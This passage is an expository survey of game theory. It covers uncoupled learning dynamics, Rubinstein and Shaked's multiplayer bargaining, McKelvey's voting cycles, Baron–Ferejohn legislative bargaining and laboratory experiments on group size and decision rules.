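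The same test would probably fail for larger groups. With ten players, practically every game contains cycles, including the connected ones, so knowing that a game has a cycle is almost useless for prediction. A useful predictor would have to measure how easily play can leave the cycles.

### What no simple rule can do

Connectivity theorems are about typical games, so they do not contradict an older result about the worst case. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) proved that when players know their own payoffs but not the others', and remember only the last round, no rule for choosing moves, even randomly, reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

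Their argument starts from a player who is already best-replying. As far as this player knows, the others are too, and the current outcome is the only equilibrium. Under any rule that always ends at an equilibrium, the player must therefore stay put. In one example, three players each choose A, B or C. If all choose C, each receives 6, and this is the only pure equilibrium. Between A and B, each player wants to differ from the one before them in a circle. If they start at A, B and A, only the first player is dissatisfied, so only the first can move. Whichever option that player switches to, again only one player can move. At most one player is ever at C, so the group never reaches the equilibrium, which is the best outcome for everyone.

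Traps like this require several neighbouring outcomes at which all players but one are content, which is exponentially unlikely in a large random game. Players can also avoid the problem by remembering one more round. Each player keeps their action if everyone has done the same thing twice in a row and the action is a best reply, and otherwise picks an action at random. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that this rule always leads to a pure equilibrium if there is one. However, it is close to blind search, because the players must hit an equilibrium by luck and then repeat it by luck before they stop. If there is only one equilibrium, this takes roughly k^(2n) rounds, or about a million for ten players with two actions each.

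In this worst-case sense, two players are the easier case. If neither player has ties among their best replies, one round of memory is enough. A player who is best-replying keeps the same action, and one who isn't picks any action at random. This is consistent with the low success rates for two players in the earlier table, because those players always moved to their best reply instead of picking at random.

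Games with no pure equilibrium are harder still. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no smooth, deterministic rule that ignores the others' payoffs converges in all games with a single equilibrium. In one of their examples, three players with two actions each are arranged in a circle, and each wants to choose differently from the next. However, Toonsi and Shamma showed in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2026) that players can do better if they may keep extra internal records, such as a running forecast of payoffs. Then, for any isolated equilibrium at which everyone uses all their actions, some rule reaches it from nearby starting points. They also showed that no single rule does so in every game, by constructing pairs of games in which any rule that works for one fails for the other.

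### The same games, with different learners

The results on connected games and those of Sanders and colleagues can apply to the same games, even though they seem to contradict each other. When Γ = 0, Sanders and colleagues also draw all payoffs independently, so a ten-player game can be connected and have a pure equilibrium while smooth learners in it wander without settling.

The difference comes from how the players move. The smooth learners' model has no randomness, so if their path leads to a chaotic attractor, they stay there. When players take turns in random order, the randomness will eventually lead them to an exit if one exists.

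Players who take turns best-replying also can't be chaotic in the sense that smooth learners are. As in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game, the number of outcomes is finite, so players who move in a fixed order must eventually repeat the same sequence of outcomes. With a random order, they may wander irregularly for a long time, or forever if there is no pure equilibrium. Two groups that start at exactly the same outcome will soon reach different ones, so this unpredictability comes from the random order and not from the growth of small errors.

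The theorems put no limit on how long play takes to reach an equilibrium, and it can take a very long time. Johnston and colleagues expect the rule in which players sometimes repeat their last action to take exponentially long. By a rough calculation, a player's switch to their best reply produces an equilibrium with probability 1/kⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 players must also be playing their best replies. With ten actions each, three players should therefore need on the order of 100 moves, four players 1,000 and ten players a billion.

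For three or four parties who can revise their positions many times, the extra paths to agreement could make a real difference. Ten parties with ten possible positions each would almost certainly still be changing their positions when the talks ended, even though a path to agreement existed throughout.

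## Dividing a sum between two bargainers and among three

Players who revise their positions by trial and error can run out of time before they agree. Bargaining theory sets this problem aside by assuming that everyone foresees how the others will respond to any offer. This assumption can determine exactly how two bargainers divide a sum of money, but it may be consistent with every division when a third bargainer has a veto.

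### Nash's solution for two

Economists used to think that the result of a negotiation depended on a vague quality called bargaining ability, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash instead ignored the haggling and listed four properties that an agreement between two rational people should have. There should be no other agreement that both prefer. Two people in identical positions should do equally well. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the agreement, and neither should changing the units used to measure either person's satisfaction.

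Only one rule has all four properties. It selects the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if they fail to agree. Suppose they are dividing £100, value money in proportion to its amount, and get nothing without an agreement. If the first person gets x, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest at £50 each. If the first person would still have £20 after a failure, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), and the first person gets £60. Attitudes to risk matter too. With no fallback and a utility of √x, which describes someone who dislikes gambles, the first person gets only £33.

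### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's rule doesn't explain how two people would reach this agreement. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed the haggling. Ann proposes a division of £100, and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he makes the next proposal, and they can alternate like this forever. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the money by δ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the gap δ(t) in the definition of the Lyapunov exponent). At δ = 0.9, £100 in the next round is worth £90 now. Much the same formulas apply if the players don't mind waiting but each refusal carries a 10% risk that the talks collapse.

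Nash equilibrium alone allows any division. If Ben vows to refuse anything below £95, for example, Ann's best reply is to offer him £95. Rubinstein therefore used a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must remain the best choice after any sequence of offers, including offers that neither player planned to make. Ben's vow fails this test if he would do worse by refusing £94 than by accepting it.

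Suppose that a proposer always gets the share a. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer, and a share of a in the next round is worth δa now. The proposer therefore offers δa and keeps the rest, so

a = 1 − δa, which gives a = 1/(1 + δ)

At δ = 0.9, Ann gets 52.6% and Ben 47.4%, and they agree in the first round.

This calculation assumes that every proposer gets the same share. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that nothing else is possible. Let M be the largest share that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the smallest. Ben can't hope for more than M in the next round, so he accepts anything above δM, and Ann can secure 1 − δM. But Ben can count on at least m in the next round, so he won't accept less than δm, and Ann can't get more than 1 − δm. Subtracting one limit from the other gives

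M − m ≤ δ(M − m)

Since δ is less than one, M and m must be equal.

Nobody can get more than 100%, so at δ = 0.9 Ben will accept anything above 90%, and a proposer gets at least 10%. A responder can then count on at least 9%, so a proposer gets at most 91%. The next two steps raise the proposer's minimum to 18.1% and lower the maximum to 83.7%, and the range keeps narrowing towards 52.6%. Two Cournot firms can deduce their equilibrium in a similar way.

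The same numbers apply to bargaining with a deadline. In the last round, the proposer can take everything, because the responder gets nothing by refusing. A proposer with two rounds left keeps 10%, one with three rounds left keeps 91%, and one with four keeps 18.1%. With 50 rounds left, the proposer keeps 52.4%, so a distant deadline has little effect on the split.

The more patient player gets a larger share. If Ann's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.8, Ann gets 71%. When the two are equally patient and the rounds become very short, their discount factor δ approaches one and the split approaches Nash's 50:50. Binmore and colleagues show that alternating offers also lead to Nash's solution when a small risk of collapse is what pushes people to agree, whatever the two players' attitudes to risk, provided the equilibrium is unique.

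They also consider what happens if Ben can refuse an offer and take a deal elsewhere. An outside deal worth £30 makes no difference, because Ben would rather stay and get £47. If it is worth £60, Ann has to match it. Economists often put such a deal into Nash's formula as d₂, which would give Ben £65 when the outside deal is worth £30. An outside deal is one way to fit a third party into a two-player model, but the modeller has to fix the third party's terms in advance.

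Even with two players, the equilibrium division is not always unique. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium outcome, because a round of delay costs a player less than one cent. *Problem Set 9 (Extensive Games III)* (Rubinstein, 2004) gives another exception, in which each round of delay costs both players the same fixed amount instead of a percentage. Every division that gives the first proposer at least that amount is then an equilibrium outcome.

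### A third bargainer with a veto

In the three-person version, Ann, Ben and Cara take turns, in that order, proposing how to divide £100 among themselves. A proposal takes effect only if both of the others accept it. If either refuses, the next person proposes.

The reasoning that worked for two players fails at the first step with three. At δ = 0.9, each responder might hope for the whole £100 in the next round, which is worth £90 now. To be sure that both accept, Ann would have to offer each of them £90, but she has only £100 to divide, so her guaranteed minimum stays at zero. Three Cournot firms get stuck at the same point when they try to deduce one another's output.

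No better argument could establish the conclusion, because Shaked showed that when δ is at least ½, every division of the money is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) reproduce his construction in *Bargaining and markets*. Herrero's 1985 dissertation and Sutton's 1986 introduction to bargaining theory discuss the difficulty of going beyond two players.

Take a lopsided division, with £10 for Ann, £10 for Ben and £80 for Cara. Everyone regards this as the current plan and follows these rules:

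- A proposer proposes the current plan.
- If a proposer asks for more than the plan gives them, the plan changes before anyone responds. The new plan gives the whole £100 to one of the other two. If the proposer offered both of them less than £50, it goes to whoever comes first in the order Ann, Ben, Cara. Otherwise it goes to the one who was due less than £50.
- A responder accepts any offer of at least δ times their share under the current plan, and refuses anything lower.

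The table shows what happens to some of Ann's possible proposals at δ = 0.9.

| Ann keeps | Ben's offer | Cara's offer | Who refuses | Ann ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **£10** | £10 | £80 | nobody | £10 |
| **£34** | £33 | £33 | Ben | nothing |
| **£20** | £60 | £20 | Cara | nothing |
| **£11** | £40 | £49 | Ben | nothing |

The second row shows a nearly equal split. Ann has asked for more than £10, so the plan now gives Ben everything. Ben refuses £33 because he expects £100 in the next round, which is worth £90 to him now. He then claims the whole sum, and Ann and Cara accept because refusing would only lead to another round in which the plan gives them nothing.

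Ann can't avoid this by being generous to one of the others. If she keeps anything at all, the other two share less than £100, so at least one of them gets less than £50. That person prefers to refuse, because getting the whole sum one round later is worth at least £50 when δ is at least ½.

The punishment must be credible. Suppose Ben's claim to the whole sum fails and it is Cara's turn. She proposes to give Ben everything because the same rules apply to her. If she asked for anything, the plan would change again to reward Ann or Ben for refusing, and she would still get nothing. Nobody can gain by breaking the rules at any point, so Ann proposes £10, £10 and £80 in the first round, and the others accept. The argument works for any other division, including one that gives everything to one person.

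With only two players, Ann could escape such a plan by offering Ben £91. He would accept regardless of his share under the plan, because he could never get more than £90 in present value by waiting. Ann no longer has this safe offer when there is a third player.

The construction is easier with more players. With n players, a proposer who keeps anything must offer at least one of the other n − 1 less than 1/(n − 1) of the money, so the construction works if δ is at least 1/(n − 1). This threshold is a third for four players and a ninth for ten, far below the δ of about 0.999 that applies if the parties make offers weekly and their only cost of waiting is interest at 5% a year. With three players the threshold is a half, and if δ were only 0.4, Ann could secure almost £20 by offering each of the others slightly more than £40.

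This is indeterminacy rather than chaos. Nobody is learning and no strategies change over time, so there is no Lyapunov exponent to calculate. In each of these equilibria, the players agree at once and correctly predict what the others will do. Measuring δ more precisely would not help a forecaster, who would need to know which plan the players expect one another to follow.

### Restoring a single answer

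The most common fix is to allow only stationary strategies, in which players ignore the history of the talks. Each player makes the same proposal whenever it is their turn, and judges an offer only by its terms and by whose turn comes next. Players can't switch plans after a greedy proposal, which rules out Shaked's punishments.

Let a be the proposer's share again. The next person in line could refuse and get a one round later, so they must receive δa now. The third person would get δa in that next round, so they must receive δ²a now. The shares add up to one, which gives

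a = 1/(1 + δ + δ²)

At δ = 0.9, the three shares are 36.9%, 33.2% and 29.9%. Herrero proved that this is the only stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium, and that larger groups follow the same pattern. With ten players, the first proposer gets 15.4%.

A known last round also makes the equilibrium unique. If three players have only one round, the proposer takes everything, a result that Rubinstein's problem set includes as an exercise. Working backwards from that round with δ = 0.9 shows that a proposer with two or three rounds left keeps 10%, one with four keeps 82.9%, and one with 50 keeps 36.7%. As the number of rounds grows, the split approaches the stationary one. Kim (2017), in *One Bite at the Apple*, likewise finds a unique equilibrium when players whose proposals fail may not propose again, which limits the number of rounds to the number of players. But if the parties can extend a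 deadline, they no longer have a fixed last round to reason back from.

Another approach lets satisfied players leave. In Krishna and Serrano (1996), *Multilateral Bargaining*, anyone who accepts an offer takes their share and goes, even if somebody else refuses. Suppose Ann keeps a and offers b to each of the others, and only Ben refuses. Cara leaves with b, and Ann and Ben are left to divide a + b by Rubinstein's two-player rules, with Ben proposing next. His share of the remainder is then 1/(1 + δ), one round later. Ann must match its present value, so

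b = δ(a + b)/(1 + δ), which gives b = δa

The same holds for Cara, so Ann gets 1/(1 + 2δ) of the sum. At δ = 0.9, Ann gets 35.7%, and Ben and Cara get 32.1% each. Ben can't receive the whole sum as a reward for refusing, because Cara has already left with part of it. Chae and Yang had earlier obtained a unique equilibrium from a related procedure.

Exit suits a company that is buying out several claimants, since each can take the money and leave, but not a treaty that has no value until everyone signs. It also requires responders to know one another's shares. In *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, Baliga and Serrano (2001) found that there are again several equilibrium outcomes if responders learn only their own shares.

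*A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) changes who loses when an offer is refused. The proposer drops out of the talks with probability 1 − δ, and the others lose nothing. The paper's example is Belgium after the 2019 election, when the largest party got the first chance to form a government but the others eventually formed one without it. Shaked's punishments fail under this rule. Suppose the plan gives everything to Ann, and it is Ben's turn to propose. Cara is supposed to accept a share of zero, but if she refuses, there is a 10% chance that Ben drops out and she bargains with Ann alone. That chance is worth 4.7% of the money to her, so she refuses.

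In this game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, for any number of players. The timing is still indeterminate, since players may agree at once or keep refusing until only one is left to take everything. The next table gives the expected shares at δ = 0.9, along with the results of the other repairs.

| Three players, δ = 0.9 | First proposer | Next in line | Last in line |
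|---|---|---|---|
| **Stationary strategies** | 36.9% | 33.2% | 29.9% |
| **Players who accept may leave** | 35.7% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| **Only the failed proposer risks elimination** | 31.6% | 33.2% | 35.2% |

Going first is an advantage under some of the repairs but not others. All of them give each player close to a third of the sum, and the differences vanish as δ approaches one.

### Memory and simplicity

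Shaked's players have to remember earlier rounds. If Ben claims the whole £100 and the others refuse, Cara needs to know what happened in the previous round to tell whether he was collecting a reward or breaking the plan. Okbay (2012), in the master's thesis *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, proved that if players' strategies can depend only on the current round and the one before it, the stationary outcome is the only one left.

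Suppose Ann could get more after some long history than she gets at the start. She could then make that later proposal in the first round. The players' strategies one round later can depend only on this proposal and the responses to it, so refusing it would have the same consequences in the first round as it would later. Anyone who would accept it later would therefore also accept it in the first round. So Ann must ask for the same share every time, and a similar argument fixes what she offers the others.

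Limiting the number of plans that players can keep track of would not have this effect, because Shaked's construction for three people needs only four plans, the original and three that each reward one person. The effect depends on how far back a player must look to know which plan applies.

In *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000) assumed instead that players prefer simpler strategies. This preference limits how long the players can delay an agreement and makes their behaviour stationary, but by itself it doesn't rule out any division. That is probably because their first result uses ordinary Nash equilibrium, which allows empty threats like Ben's vow to hold out for £95. When they added noise, only the stationary subgame-perfect division survived.

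### Reasons for and against stationarity

Binmore and colleagues think that stationarity is "hard to justify" in Rubinstein's game. A strategy describes both what a player will do and what the others believe about that player. Suppose Ann is supposed to offer a 50:50 split but has demanded 60:40 in every round so far. Under stationary strategies, Ben must still believe that she will offer 50:50 next time. Real negotiators learn from such behaviour, and many deliberately reward or punish it. The restriction is also unnecessary in the two-player game, where the equilibrium is stationary anyway, but with three players it is the only thing that singles out one equilibrium.

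Chatterjee and Sabourian present their results as a justification for stationary strategies when complexity is costly. Ambrus and Lu (2013) defend them differently, using a model with a deadline in which players can make offers at random moments in continuous time. Similar models with separate rounds can approximate only those subgame-perfect equilibria in which play depends on the current state and not on how it came about. The others seem to be artefacts of treating time as continuous. This result agrees with the calculation for a distant deadline, but it doesn't apply to talks that could go on forever.

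Shaked's equilibria require all three people to share the same expectation about the division and about how it changes after each greedy proposal, but the theory doesn't explain where they would get it. Custom or an earlier agreement might lead them to expect equal shares, but it is harder to imagine either leading them to expect £10, £10 and £80. So the result is better evidence that rationality and patience don't determine the division than that every division is equally plausible.

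The assumption of stationarity therefore has good support when the talks have a firm end, or when the negotiators are simple programs or representatives who are often replaced. For governments with long memories and no deadline, the assumption is mostly a convenience, so a prediction that relies on it warrants less confidence than its precision suggests.

### Nash's rule with more players

Nash's axioms select a single agreement for any number of players, provided that everyone must consent and a single refusal leaves them all with their disagreement payoffs. This agreement maximises the product of all the players' gains, which gives Ann, Ben and Cara £33.33 each. Unlike the strategic model, the axiomatic one still has a unique solution with three players, because its axioms describe the agreement itself and omit the threats that might support a different one. They also omit majorities and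 coalitions that could go ahead without the other players.

The two approaches don't always agree, even when strategies are stationary. Kultti and Vartiainen (2009) proved in *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* that stationary outcomes approach Nash's solution as rounds become very short, provided the boundary of what the players can jointly achieve is smooth. Smoothness means, roughly, that the players can trade small gains and losses in any combination. In their counterexample, Ann and Ben divide £100 while Cara receives a separate, fixed benefit from any agreement. Cara can veto agreements and takes her turn to propose, but she doesn't care how the other two divide the money.

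Nash's rule gives Ann and Ben £50 each. The stationary equilibrium that Kultti and Vartiainen describe gives Ann £33 and Ben £67 when the rounds are very short. (The exact example has other stationary equilibria, but a slight change to it leaves only one, close to this split.) If Ben refuses Ann's proposal, he makes the next one, but if Ann refuses Ben's, she has to wait until Cara has made one. Ann therefore loses twice as much as Ben from delay.

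At δ = 0.9, Ann gets £36.90 in the three-player equilibrium when she proposes first. A two-player model without Cara, whom an analyst might reasonably leave out because she has no stake in the division, would predict £52.63. If Cara's turn came between Ann's and Ben's instead of after Ben's, Ann would have the advantage.

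## Voting, coalitions and the size of the group

Cara could affect the division between Ann and Ben because any agreement needed her consent. If two votes out of three are enough, she has no veto, and any two can agree at the expense of the third. This can't happen with only two bargainers, because a majority of two is both of them. With three or more parties, subgroups can act against the rest, which makes agreements unstable however the parties learn.

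### Every division loses to another

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara divide £100 by majority vote, and each votes for whichever division gives them more. An equal split loses to a division that gives Ann and Ben £50 each. Cara can then offer Ben £60 and keep £40, which both of them prefer. Ann can reply by offering Cara £50 and keeping £50, and so on. Every division can be defeated, because at least one person receives money, and the other two can vote to share that person's money between themselves.

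In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can overturn. Here the core is empty, and it stays empty in larger groups under any rule short of unanimity. If a proposal needs nine votes out of ten, nine members can still vote to take the tenth member's share. Under unanimity, every division of the full £100 is in the core, because any change would leave someone worse off.

### From one policy to almost any other

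Majority voting is more stable when people choose a single number, such as how much to spend on schools. If everyone prefers amounts closer to their own favourite, the median favourite beats every alternative. This stability usually disappears when people vote on two or more issues at once.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara set a council's spending on roads and schools. Ann wants to spend £40 million on each. Ben wants £60 million for roads and £40 million for schools, and Cara wants the reverse. Each votes for the policy closer to their favourite, measured in a straight line on a graph with roads on one axis and schools on the other. Spending starts at £45 million on each, and someone else chooses the proposals.

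| Vote | Roads | Schools | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 45 | 45 | |
| **1** | 45 | 36 | Ann and Ben |
| **2** | 63 | 54 | Ben and Cara |
| **3** | 18 | 54 | Ann and Cara |
| **4** | 45 | 81 | Ben and Cara |
| **5** | 45 | 0 | Ann and Ben |

In the last vote, Ann and Ben choose to spend nothing on schools because 0 is slightly closer to 40 than 81 is. All three would now rather go back to the start.

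Each time, the agenda-setter draws a line through two voters' favourite policies and reflects the current policy across it. Both voters are exactly as far from the reflected point as from the current policy, so a proposal slightly short of that point makes both better off, and they outvote the third voter, who objects.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that if no policy beats all the others, all policies belong to a single cycle, as *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* recounts. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended this to nearly any preferences, as long as they are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. A series of majority votes can then lead from virtually any policy to any other, even one that every voter likes less.

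The exceptions require a rare symmetry. If Ann's favourite were 50 and 50, it would lie on the line between Ben's and Cara's, and no policy could beat it. Even a slight move off that line would allow some policy to beat it.

### A chaos theorem without chaos

Political scientists call McKelvey's result a chaos theorem because majority preferences don't rank the policies in a consistent order. This isn't chaos in the Lyapunov sense. The theorem shows which paths between policies exist, but it has no rule that determines the next policy from the current one, so there is no rate at which nearby starting points separate.

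In the council example, small errors in the starting point disappear. If spending on roads started at 45.1 instead of 45, all five votes would go the same way and lead to exactly the same policies. The theorem describes something closer to indeterminacy than to chaos, since preferences alone don't determine where the group ends up. But anyone who knows the agenda and the voters' preferences can predict the result.

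### What holds majorities in place

One reply to McKelvey is that real institutions restrict what people can propose and when. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one issue at a time. In the example, the median favourite is 40 for both roads and schools, so the council settles on Ann's favourite policy. Ben and Cara would both prefer 50 for each, but they would have to change both budgets at once, which the procedure forbids. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast developed this idea into a general account of how procedures create stability that preferences alone can't. A weakness of this account is that members can also vote on procedures, and Ben and Cara have enough votes to change this one.

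Voters' foresight also limits the agenda-setter. Suppose the three voters know all five proposals in advance and understand that the winner of the last vote becomes policy. In the fourth vote, they would see that accepting 81 for schools leads to 0, so a majority would reject it. Working backwards in the same way, they would accept only the first proposal and end at 45 for roads and 36 for schools.

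Theorists have used this kind of reasoning to define a smaller set of likely outcomes. One policy covers a second if a majority prefers the first to the second and every policy that beats the first also beats the second. The uncovered set contains every policy that no other policy covers, so it excludes the last policy in the table, which the starting policy covers. Shepsle and Weingast showed that farsighted voters never end up at a policy that their starting point covers.

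The uncovered set is much less useful for dividing money. Take any division that gives all three people something, and suppose Ann and Ben prefer a second one. A third division could give Cara slightly more than the second does, Ben nothing and Ann the rest. Ann and Cara would vote for the third over the second, but Ben and Cara would vote for the first over the third. So the second division doesn't cover the first, and neither does any other, which means the uncovered set includes every division that gives all three people something.

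On policy issues, a larger electorate can make it harder for an agenda-setter to move policy. The limit depends on the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' favourite policies on either side. One round of voting can increase policy's distance from the circle's centre by at most twice the radius. In the example the radius is about 5.9, so reaching the last policy takes at least four rounds. If many voters' favourites are scattered at random and symmetrically around a centre, all these lines pass close to it and the circle is small. The radius typically shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so with four times as many voters the agenda-setter needs about twice as many rounds to move policy equally far.

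### Bargaining under majority rule

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, replaced the outside agenda-setter with the members. In each round, a member drawn at random proposes how to divide a sum of money, and everyone votes. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise the money's value is multiplied by the discount factor δ, and a new draw decides who proposes next. The empty core does not cause an endless cycle in this model, because nobody can reopen an agreement once it has passed.

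Suppose the players use stationary strategies, so that they ignore the history of the talks. Before each draw, all n members have the same prospects, worth 1/n of the money. A member who expects this in the next round will accept δ/n now. With an odd number of members, the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 other votes, buys exactly that many, and keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

Under unanimity, the proposer has to pay all n − 1 others. The next table compares the two rules.

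| Proposer's share, δ = 0.9 | 2 members | 3 members | 7 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority** | 55% | 70% | 61% | 55% |
| **Unanimity** | 55% | 40% | 23% | 11% |

In a group of three, Ann might propose 70% for herself, 30% for Ben and nothing for Cara. An analyst who modelled only Ann and Ben, the two who get money, would predict 45% for Ben. Cara's presence lowers Ben's share by 15% of the sum, because he knows that Ann or Cara could leave him out if he refuses.

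As with unanimous bargaining among three, the answer is unique only because the strategies are stationary. Baron and Ferejohn proved that with at least five members, any division can be an equilibrium outcome if

δ > (n + 2)/(2(n − 1))

This requires δ to be above 0.875 for five members, 0.75 for seven and 0.515 for 101, so larger groups need less patience.

A rough calculation shows why a larger group helps. To defeat a greedy proposal in a group of five, three of the other four members must refuse it. The three with the lowest offers are offered at most three quarters of the money in total. If δ is above ¾, they could all gain by refusing and sharing the whole sum in the next round. In a group of three, both of the others must refuse. A proposer who takes very little can offer them nearly everything, so they would lose more from a round's delay than they would gain by refusing.

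Even with three members, the outcome may not be unique. Li (2014), in *Multiplicity of Equilibrium Payoffs in Three-Player Baron-Ferejohn Model*, found a wide range of equilibrium payoffs, which grows towards the full set of possible divisions as δ approaches one.

These punishments, like Shaked's, require members to remember earlier rounds, and the course notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011) object that newly elected members won't have that memory. Members may also be indifferent about whether to punish, which makes the threat weak. The result also depends on what the members are bargaining over. When they choose a point on a single scale, such as a tax rate, instead of dividing something, greater patience narrows the equilibrium outcomes towards the median member's favourite.

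### Experiments with three and seven people

In the stationary equilibrium, the first proposal always passes, whatever the size of the group. In the laboratory, some first proposals fail. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. The money shrank by 10% each time a proposal failed, and the students played 15 games with changing partners. Everyone made a proposal and voted on all three, and the computer then picked one to count. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity.

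Many students began with equal splits, but under majority rule they learned to leave someone out. In the last ten games, more than three quarters of proposals gave one person nothing. In those proposals, the included partner received 42% on average, well above the predicted 30%. Under unanimity, nearly all proposers asked for between 31% and 40%.

Students also refused low offers more often under unanimity. They turned down 64% of offers at the predicted level, compared with 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that people who can veto the next proposal have less to fear from refusing this one.

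In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) tested with 101 participants whether group size matters, comparing groups of three with groups of seven. The small groups divided £20 and the large ones £50, and each failure to agree halved the money.

| First-round proposals | Majority, 3 people | Majority, 7 people | Unanimity, 3 people | Unanimity, 7 people |
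|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | 88% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| **Average share the proposer asked for** | 40% | 25% | 36% | 18% |
| **Share predicted by the stationary equilibrium** | 83% | 76% | 66% | 52% |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules. One reason is that proposers asked for a larger multiple of an equal share, which under majority rule rose from 1.21 in groups of three to 1.75 in groups of seven. A proposer who buys only the votes needed for a majority also needs three partners in a group of seven, compared with one in a group of three, and a single refusal can defeat the proposal.

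Under unanimity, group size had a smaller effect than one would predict by multiplying individual acceptance rates. In groups of three, people accepted 84% of the proposals that others made. If six people each accepted independently at that rate, only 35% of proposals would pass in a group of seven, but 67% did. People in the larger groups accepted 91% of proposals, and their refusals must have tended to fall on the same proposals.

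The experiment doesn't support the 1962 conjecture by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that unanimity becomes disproportionately costly as groups grow. The gap between the two rules was 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With only eight sessions, though, the test was not very sensitive. Miller and Vanberg also didn't find that individuals in large groups bargain harder when they vote on comparable offers.

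The participants could not talk to each other, which may matter a great deal. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) reports that communication eliminated costly delays under unanimity in another experiment.

### When a good fallback hurts

A better fallback never hurts a player in a two-player model, but it can when three players decide by majority, because the others may prefer a partner who will accept less. Miller and colleagues tested this with groups of three dividing 100 tokens. After each failed proposal, there was a ⅓ chance that the talks would end and each player would receive a fallback payment. The three payments were 20, 20 and 20 in some games; 0, 20 and 40 in others; and 0, 0 and 60 in the rest.

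Under unanimity, the stationary equilibrium gives each player their fallback plus an equal share of what remains. With fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, the expected payoffs are about 13, 13 and 73. Under majority rule, the two players without a fallback will accept smaller offers, so proposers should tend to leave out the player with a fallback of 60.

In the laboratory, the player with the best fallback did earn the most under unanimity. Under majority rule, others included that player in their coalitions significantly less often, but the player's average payoff was significantly lower only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60. Proposals failed very often under unanimity. The difference between the two rules was larger than in earlier experiments, especially when the fallbacks were unequal.

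### Groups of language models

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran negotiations among up to ten language models. A 2026 Princeton thesis with the same title reports a preliminary finding that, in groups of more than two, more capable models can keep and sometimes extend their advantage over weaker ones as coalitions form and players converge on an obvious proposal. This finding is about who gains from an agreement, not whether larger groups have more trouble reaching one.

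### Commitments that must all fit together

Negotiators often restrict their own options before talks begin, for instance by promising voters at home that they won't accept less than a certain amount. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, added such promises to Baron and Ferejohn's game. Before each round, every player announces a minimum share. Each announcement binds the player who made it with probability ρ. Otherwise the player finds a loophole and can accept less. A randomly chosen player then makes a proposal.

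Under unanimity, the players agree at once if each demands only 1/n. But a player might ask for a little more, hoping that somebody else will find a loophole and leave money to spare. The extra demand pays off if at least one of the n − 1 others has a loophole and the player isn't the proposer, who would have collected the spare money anyway. If nobody else has a loophole, the deal fails and the player loses the same amount. The modest demands are therefore stable only if

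ρⁿ⁻¹ ≥ (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

The more players there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a loophole, so each commitment has to be more reliable to discourage greed.

An equilibrium also always exists in which each player makes the largest demand that could succeed if all the others found loopholes in their own commitments. The players then agree only in rounds where at most one commitment binds.

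| | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest ρ at which modest demands are stable** | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| **Chance of agreement per round with the largest demands, ρ = 0.5** | 75% | 50% | 19% | 1% |

With ρ = 0.5, two players can agree without delay, but three can't. Ten players need 93 rounds on average to agree if they make the largest demands, which is a long time for governments that meet once or twice a year.

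As the time between rounds shrinks, however, a loophole becomes unlikely in any one round, and modest demands are stable again. The wasteful equilibria also remain, so the outcome depends on what the players expect of one another. In one of these equilibria, the players wait until someone finds a loophole, and adding players helps because the first loophole comes sooner.

If the voting rule allows the group to proceed without even one member, no stationary equilibrium involves delay. Proposers leave out whoever demands the most, so the players undercut one another until nobody makes an aggressive commitment. The power to exclude a member empties the core, but it also stops any single member from holding out for more.

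Miettinen and Vanberg think their model fits the European Union and the World Trade Organization, where major negotiations stalled after membership grew. The evidence is weak because much else changed over the same period, and the laboratory experiments on group size did not let people make commitments. The model also assumes that any delay is wasteful and that an excluded member loses only its share of the gains. In practice, a majority can adopt a policy that leaves the excluded member worse off than before. Miettinen and Vanberg therefore suggest that governments reluctant to accept ordinary majority voting might accept a rule that requires all but one to agree.

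## Breaking a many-party negotiation into two-party deals

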